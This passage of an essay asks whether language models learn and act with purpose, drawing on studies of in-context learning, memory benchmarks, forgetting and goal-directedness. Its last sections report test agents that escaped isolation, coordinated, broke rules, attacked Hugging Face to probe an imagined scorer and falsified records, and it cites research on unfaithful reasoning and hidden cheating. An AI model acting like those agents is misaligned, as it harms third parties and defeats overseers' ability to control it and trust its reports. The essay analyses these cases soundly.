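This rises from 39 per cent after three examples to 72 per cent after four and 91 per cent after five. The model improves quickly, but both tasks were available to it from the start. Similarly, a pianist who hears a few bars, recognises a waltz and joins in has found out what the band is playing, but learned to play waltzes long before.

Testing whether models can do more than this requires tasks that they haven't seen. In *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), Niu et al. mainly used sequences of random tokens (the units of text that a model processes), which could not have been in the training data. They concluded that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but does not amount to running an independent symbolic algorithm.

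De Wynter ran the largest of these experiments for *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025). He used a definition from learning theory that requires a learner to keep its error low even when new cases come from a different distribution than the examples. He tested four models on nine tasks with artificial alphabets, so that they had to rely on the examples rather than on their knowledge of language. Each prompt contained 0 to 100 examples, and the main results cover 1.89 million predictions per model.

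Average accuracy rose with more examples and peaked at 50 to 100, far more than the handful people often say is enough. Results varied widely between tasks. Joshua Berkowitz's *Is In-Context Learning*, a summary of the study, reports about 94 per cent accuracy for finding a fixed pattern in a string, but only 61 per cent for deciding whether one string is another written backwards. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the second task, since the test sets were balanced. On half of the tasks, older methods such as decision trees beat the models' average.

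In one variation, de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words. With enough examples, the models did about as well as with sensible instructions. They could not have recognised the task from a description, so they must have got it from the examples. However, accuracy fell as the test strings differed more from the examples, especially when the prompt made the models write out intermediate steps. He concluded that in-context learning is "mathematically a form of learning, albeit not a robust one".

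The accuracy figures are limited evidence about the models of 2026, because the newest of the four models dates from 2024 and de Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. His definition also sets a high standard. The CoinRun agent failed when the coin moved and KataGo failed against an unusual attack, but both can still reasonably be said to have learned something, though it was narrower than their designers wanted. The same is true of de Wynter's models.

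Other researchers use "learning" more freely. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) write that a language model can learn new patterns while in use. *Nested Learning* (2025) counts any ability to adapt to a given context as in-context learning and links it to associative memory, Loeb's old criterion for animals. The dispute is therefore partly about words, but experiments can settle how far the improvement extends to new cases and how long it lasts.

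### The same model before and after

Under Mitchell's definition, a program learns if its performance at a task improves with experience. Suppose a model labels 50 per cent of binary strings correctly without examples and 85 per cent with fifty examples in its context. The examples are the experience, labelling strings is the task, and accuracy is the measure, so the model has learned. The user then starts a new conversation, and accuracy returns to 50 per cent. Accuracy is then the same as it was before the first conversation, so by that comparison the model has not learned.

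The two verdicts differ because the definition doesn't specify what counts as the program or when to measure it. The combination of weights and context improved, although the weights themselves stayed the same. A developer can run the same weights in many conversations at once, and at any moment some combinations will have learned to label the strings while others have not.

In a new conversation, the model needs just as many examples as before, because the earlier ones left no trace in it. People usually relearn forgotten material faster than they learned it the first time. This difference counts against saying that the model learned and then forgot, even though people often forget what they learn and the response that Grey Walter trained into CORA died away as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes in-context learning as suffering from "long-term memory loss", which is apt as long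 as it is understood that nothing had entered long-term memory.

An assistant with a store can keep what it learns for later conversations. If it saves a note that "yes" means an even number of zeros, it can label strings well from the start of the next conversation. Under Mitchell's definition, it has learned from experience, although its weights are still the same. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, whose argument the next section discusses, denies that language models learn from experience, so it matters whether a claim about learning concerns the model alone or the assistant with its store.

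### Tests of long-term memory

OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) describes three generations of memory in ChatGPT. From April 2024, ChatGPT saved notes during a conversation, usually in response to a strong cue such as "remember that". In April 2025 OpenAI added dreaming, a background process that reviews past chats and collects what may be useful later. The 2026 version relies on an improved form of dreaming. OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT carries facts forward, follows the user's preferences and keeps its information up to date.

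In OpenAI's test of factual recall, the 2024 system scored 41.5 per cent and the new system scored 82.8 per cent, according to Inbenta's *OpenAI ChatGPT Dreaming V3 Doubles Memory Recall, Rolls Out to All Users* (2026). Aesop Academy (2026) gives 67.9 per cent for the 2025 system. This is a large improvement, but the newest system still failed about one time in six, and OpenAI was testing its own product.

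Even an assistant that keeps every note can rely on outdated information, which is a typical failure. In an example from OpenAI, a user who has returned from Singapore asks for takeaway food that evening, and ChatGPT recommends restaurants in Singapore. Its saved notes can also contradict each other, as the technology site Thurrott reports from OpenAI's announcement.

Researchers have built public tests for several of these abilities. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) describes LongMemEval, in which a model answers questions about conversation histories of about 115,000 tokens. Some questions require combining information from several conversations, noticing that a fact has changed, or declining to answer when the history lacks the information. Another test, BEAM, extends to 10 million tokens. All the conversational tests the paper describes score answers, while its own test, MERIT, scores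 actions. The harder part of MERIT checks whether an agent acts on the latest value of something that has changed. For example, an agent could correctly state a customer's new address but still send the parcel to the old one.

*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces Memora, a test in which an assistant must combine information from several conversations without using memories that later conversations have made invalid. A system that retrieves everything would do badly.

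Yu and Hu (2026), in *VitaBench*, look at an earlier step, when a system decides whether to keep a memory exactly, compress it, merge it with others or delete it. They compared the best choice over a short period with the best choice over the full test period. The two differed in 60.2 per cent of cases in one part of the test and 56.5 per cent in the other. For example, compressing "allergic to peanuts but fine with almonds" to "has a nut allergy" may do no harm this week but will cause trouble when the user wants to bake with almonds.

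Tests of assistants' memory measure different things, so no single score shows how well assistants remember. One of the best recent results comes from *RPMem* (2026), which keeps its record of past sessions in learned parameters instead of text notes. It averaged 86.53 per cent on one test, across seven variants of the earlier conversation history. On another test, with five language models, it scored 6 to 20 percentage points higher than giving the model either no history or the whole history, whichever did better. A longer context is therefore not always a substitute for a good memory, even when the whole history fits in it.

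Tests for agents are also beginning to include professional tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses the results of such tasks to judge whether agents reuse knowledge, and it lets each system decide what to retain. A memory store also creates a security problem. Xu and colleagues warn that if an agent automatically saves untrusted text, a malicious instruction on a web page can enter the store and affect later sessions. If the agent had only a context window, the instruction would disappear at the end of the conversation.

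### Writing new facts into the weights

If an assistant could update its weights during use, it would not need notes. One practical reason developers avoid this is that benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals all apply to one specific set of weights, as *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out. After an update, nobody knows whether the old results still hold.

The other reason is catastrophic forgetting, which *Beyond Static Models* (2026) defines as a sharp decline in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones. It happens because different tasks use the same weights. For example, if a network has two weights, a and b, and task A requires a + b to equal 10, training might set both to 5. Task B uses only b and requires it to equal 1. Training on B alone changes b from 5 to 1, so a + b falls to 6. Ashby had the same difficulty with his homeostat, which lost its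 old solution when it adapted to new conditions.

The small network can do both tasks if a is 9 and b is 1, and training would produce such values if the network practised A alongside B. Researchers call this rehearsal. Another remedy is to freeze a and b and add a third weight, used only for task B, with a value of −4. This protects task A completely, but the network grows with every new task.

*CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that learns from feedback on its work after release and uses rehearsal, replaying earlier experiences as it updates. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several methods. Reinforcement learning during use adapted best to changed facts, but it was sensitive to errors in the reward. Other kinds of change required other methods, and some required no updates to the weights.

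In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting fact by fact. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a sequence of twenty invented facts, including that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some test questions required recalling a fact, and others required using it, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

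An experiment compared two ways of teaching language models twenty facts, one after another. In the first, the model saw the same statement of each fact repeatedly in two formats. In the second, it saw 24 varied examples for each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After one fact, models trained by repetition could often state it but not use it. After all twenty, the model trained by repetition correctly answered only 1 per cent of questions about the first nineteen facts, compared with 46 per cent for the model trained on varied examples.

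O'Neill and colleagues then tested whether the training on the old fact or the training on the later ones made the difference. They taught the model one fact, then ten others, and varied the two kinds of training separately. The table gives the share of questions about the original fact that the model still answered correctly.

| Training on the original fact | Later facts by repetition | Later facts by varied examples |
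|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model retained the original fact depended on how it learned the later facts. Learning the original fact from varied examples did not protect it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to store something important in the weights, because whether the model retains it depends on future training.

Even a score of 46 per cent would be dangerously low if the fact were a user's allergy. The original model scored 91 per cent with the fact in its prompt, though the grading was more lenient. This suggests that the context window is a much safer place for a single fact about a user. The experiment does not show that continual learning is impossible, because it covers only small models and invented facts, most of which contradict common knowledge.

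Some of the forgotten facts had also left a trace. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the probability that the model gave to a sentence stating each fact. In 54 cases, a model trained by repetition failed every question about a fact at the end, but in the median case 69 per cent of the rise in the sentence's log-probability from training remained. Someone who only asked the model questions would therefore wrongly conclude that nothing of the fact was left. Retraining the model on one of these facts, and on a new one for comparison, would show whether the trace makes relearning faster, as it usually does in people.

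## Language-model agents: evidence of purpose

A language-model agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools and receives the results. If a user asks one to repair a program, the model writes a command, other software runs it, and the output goes into the context window before the model writes the next command. If the program fails a test, the agent can change something and try again. It then pursues the same end by different means, which was William James's mark of purpose.

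Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, denies that language models have goals. He argued this in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

### Is predicting text a goal?

Sutton's argument starts from how animals learn. An animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts. To adjust in the right direction, it needs some way to tell better from worse, which a goal provides. In reinforcement learning, for example, the right action is the one that brings reward. A language model learns from text what a person said in a given situation, but in normal use it gets no signal about whether its own reply was right. Without a goal, Sutton said, "There's no right thing to say", so the model has nothing to learn from.

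Patel answered that the model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a goal because it "doesn't change the world". When a model trains on the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", the sentence is already written, so the next word will be "mat" whether the model gives it a probability of 0.2 or 0.9. Training does reduce the model's errors, much as negative feedback reduces the distance to a target, but the training procedure, not the model, measures the error and changes the weights.

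In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described imitation as reinforcement learning with a horizon of one token. This doesn't answer Sutton, because with a horizon that short the model never has to deal with the consequences of its actions.

Sutton's point holds for this first stage of training, but when a model is in use, each token it writes becomes part of the text it continues from, and an agent can delete a file by writing a command. Developers also train models by rewarding them, for instance for solving a mathematical problem or writing code that passes its tests. Patel pointed out that a model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of getting the problems right.

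Sutton granted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He thought mathematics was a special case, closer to planning, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. An agent with tools also has to learn at least some of the consequences of its actions. It cannot deduce whether a command will work on a computer it knows little about, so it has to run the command and look at the result.

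He also said that language models are never really surprised, because they don't change when something unexpected happens. Patel countered with the example of a model that notices halfway through a problem that its approach is wrong and starts again. Both descriptions are accurate, because the model's context changes during the task while its weights stay the same. Fixed weights limit what the agent can carry into its next task, but they don't show that it lacks a goal during the current one. A torpedo, for example, can steer toward a ship without improving from one run to the next.

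### Ability and effort

An agent that fails at a task may be unable to do it, or it may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They defined goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities toward a given goal, and calculated it as

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

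In one of their tasks, an agent has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of a tenth of the block's height. If two blocks are 8 and 8.5 centimetres high and the agent measures each once, it will mistake the shorter one for the taller about a third of the time. If it averages 16 measurements of each, it will do so about 4 per cent of the time.

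To find out how well a model could measure, Everitt and colleagues gave it a separate task in which it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the towers that an agent with the same errors would build if it always chose the two blocks it thought were highest. Suppose, for illustration, that towers built from random choices average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers average 17, and the model's own towers average 16.5. The model's score is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75.

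Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest.

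The distinction also matters in a task where the agents had to plan and build two towers of similar height while the software sometimes replaced their action with a random one or inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. No model did this perfectly, but the two leading models scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building specified towers but did no better than the others at the whole task, so its score was lower.

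The models ranked roughly the same across the tasks, and this ranking mostly matched the one from a test of persistence, in which a tower of blocks fell and the agent could rebuild it or give up. Adding encouragement to the instructions improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

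A low score may not mean that a model has little purpose. As Everitt and colleagues pointed out, developers may have trained it to keep its answers short and finish promptly, which could explain why a model takes only one measurement. Their method tests only the goal in the instructions. A high score is also weak evidence of purpose. With the window wide open, the thermostat runs its furnace continuously, which is all it can do, so it would score 1 for keeping the room warm. The formula is useful for comparing systems that already have a goal in some sense, but it can't establish that they have one.

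### A useless key and an unfinished count

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent keeps to its goal when something else might attract it. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, navigate small mazes described in text. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference to its performance, so it wasn't just relying on a habit such as moving right.

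In tests by Arghal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B fetched the key and reached the goal every time a locked door blocked the way. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of the runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it toward the key. They suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues' agent also collected keys it didn't need, but it had earned reward by using keys, whereas GPT-OSS-20B had only its instructions, which gave the key no value.

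Agents can also stop too early. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to produce a certain number of distinct valid items and checked the count externally. The agents took sensible individual steps but submitted duplicates, or claimed to have finished when they hadn't. In one kind of task, agents with ordinary control software never finished. Software that kept a list of the remaining work raised the success rate to 25 to 50 per cent. Some of an agent's persistence, like some of an assistant's memory, can therefore come from outside the model.

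An agent's goal can also weaken under pressure from what is in its context window, which is the subject of *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). Any test that lasts only a few steps can miss this, because an agent that keeps to its goal for ten steps might not keep to it for a thousand.

### The rhyme before the line

In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a goal inside a language model. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". The researchers found activity that corresponded to "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. This suggests that the model did not wait until the end of the second line to choose a rhyme.

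They then altered this activity. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit", which also rhymes. When they put in "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green", even though this didn't rhyme.

The earlier words in the line also changed to lead up to the new ending. This is better evidence of a goal than a change in the last word alone, because it shows that a state concerning a future word helped determine the words leading to it. Perry required something like this when he said that an expectation must help cause the act. But the goal lasted only one line, and the researchers' methods gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

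Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map from their maze agent's internal activity, which usually put the goal within two squares of its true position. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map. This suggests that the agent was often heading for the goal but was mistaken about where things were. Some of the matches could be luck, because two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal in an open maze.

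A decoder could also recover some of the agent's plans. Before the agent wrote out its reasoning, the decoder predicted the agent's next five moves exactly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. After the reasoning, it predicted the single next move more accurately but long sequences less accurately.

It was harder to show that the agent used this information. When Arghal and colleagues altered one layer of the network at the points where they had read the map, it had no effect. They could change the agent's choices only by altering every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. There is therefore less experimental evidence that the map affects behaviour than that the planned rhyme does.

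*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for three marks of a goal in a model's internal activity, taken from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning: pre-commitment, plasticity and persistence. Persistence here means that the representation of the goal lasts while the model writes a series of tokens. The paper distinguishes this from continuing to pursue a goal despite obstacles. McDougall's guinea-pig showed the second kind of persistence. Evidence of the first kind is not evidence of the second, because a model could represent its goal throughout a task and still give up at the first obstacle.

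### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

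OpenAI at first reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder. It then let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

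The best evidence for this is that the agents could already produce the correct flag for any task, having worked out how within hours of setting up their main message board. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail them if they had obtained the flag in the wrong way. Many agents also had tasks that they believed, often correctly, were impossible by the permitted method. So another copy of the flag would have been no use to them, but information about the scorer might have helped them fool it.

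Their next actions fit this explanation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports Ajeya Cotra's observation that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers. McDougall expected striving to stop when it reached its natural end, so the continued coordination is evidence that the answers weren't that end. Agents that had nearly used up their budgets also volunteered to submit their work in ways that might reveal something about the scorer to the others, at the risk of failing their own tasks.

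The investigators also had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and an interest in solutions, or in records of other agents' attempts, in 89. At least 86 agents must therefore have had both interests, and the difference between 97 and 89 is too small to show which was stronger. The second category is also ambiguous, because a record of another agent's attempt could contain a solution or show how the scorer had judged that attempt. The stated reasons show that agents were interested in the scorer, but what the agents already had is better evidence that this interest was their main motive.

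Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications in detail. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. It would be more reliable to run an experiment in a simulated environment, giving some agents the scorer's code and others a set of legitimate solutions, to see which group stopped pursuing the attack. The investigators couldn't do this with the model responsible for about 95 per cent of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

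The check that the agents were trying to get past did not exist. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up a scorer that read the agents' records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. This is the missing-goal problem again, on a large scale. Rosenblueth and Wiener's account cannot explain what the agents did, because no signal from the imaginary check could have guided them. A false belief can explain it, as in the case of the man and his lost keys.

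This explanation works even if the agents' "belief" is not like a person's. The belief can be traced to the paper they read, appears in their reasoning, and accounts for several days of work that would otherwise make little sense.

### Stated reasons as evidence

Taylor thought that people know their own purposes without inferring them, but psychologists have since found that people can be wrong about their reasons. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when asked why they had chosen it.

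Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. But inside the network, one path had estimated the size of the sum while another had worked out the last digit. The model was presumably copying how people explain addition.

That explanation came after the fact, whereas the Hugging Face agents wrote their reasoning before they acted. It became part of the context for their next action, so it could at least have influenced what they did. But written reasoning can leave things out. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Those models are now old,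 and newer ones may mention such influences more or less often. The result still shows that a motive missing from a model's written reasoning may have influenced what it did.

A motive that does appear in a model's reasoning is better evidence, especially if the model has no apparent reason to invent it. The Hugging Face agents wrote openly about cheating, and some seemed to assume that the scorer would not look at their reasoning. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI also tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning. This matters because in 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model penalised for writing about cheating could learn to keep cheating without writing about it.

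Some conclusions depend more than others on the agents' stated reasons. The agents' actions independently support the claim that they wanted to understand the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", although they made considerable efforts to falsify records. This claim is less secure because a false record looks the same whether the agent made it to fool a scorer or a person, so the investigators had to rely mainly on what the agents wrote.

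Wijk and colleagues also found that at least 96 of the records contained false results that agents had planted. All those they noticed were small and obvious tests, but they acknowledged that more careful falsification would have been harder to find. Even the records of the agents' behaviour are therefore not completely independent of the agents.

### Whose purpose is it?

Samuel held that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's intentions or follow from them. This view is more plausible for language-model agents than it was for his checkers program. An agent does nothing until someone gives it a task, usually in plain words. Two agents with the same weights can pursue opposite goals at once because their users asked them to. Developers trained the model to follow such requests, and nothing in the agent goes on wanting the result after the run ends, though the user may.

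On this view, the attack on Hugging Face is no exception. OpenAI set the agents a test, and its training had made them persistent in trying to pass it. They attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, as a means to passing the test. Each step is a "subsidiary intention" in Samuel's sense, so the agents seem to have no purpose of their own.

If the purpose was OpenAI's, it should help explain what the agents did when what OpenAI wanted differed from what would earn a passing score. OpenAI wanted to know whether the agents could exploit a particular weakness. Their instructions told them to use only that weakness and said that they would fail if they used another method. The agents discussed this rule at length and recognised that the attack was outside their task, but most of those on the message board at the time joined it anyway. Someone who knew only what OpenAI wanted would have expected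 them to stop.

A defender of Samuel's view could say that the purpose came from training rather than the instructions. Perhaps training rewarded passing tests so consistently that the agents pursued a pass at the expense of everything else. That may well be true, although Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose. But the origin of a purpose does not settle whose it is. In the CoinRun experiment, the designers' reward caused the agent to run past the coin to the end of the level, which was never the designers' own aim.

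The agents that risked their own tasks to help the others are harder to reconcile with Samuel's view, since nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. But many of them believed they had already lost any chance of passing, which weakens the evidence. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations. Even so, to predict what such an agent would do next, an observer had to know what the other agents were asking of it, and the user's request was a poor guide.

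Samuel's view fits the agents in that they had no evident stake in the outcome. They resemble the homeostat rather than the kitten by the fire, since the model can run again with the same weights after a failed test. These experiments don't show that success or failure matters to language-model agents, so they don't establish purpose if purpose requires such a stake. But if it requires only a goal that guides action, survives obstacles and can rest on a mistake, the agents that spent days trying to get past an imaginary check had a purpose, though not the one OpenAI had given them.
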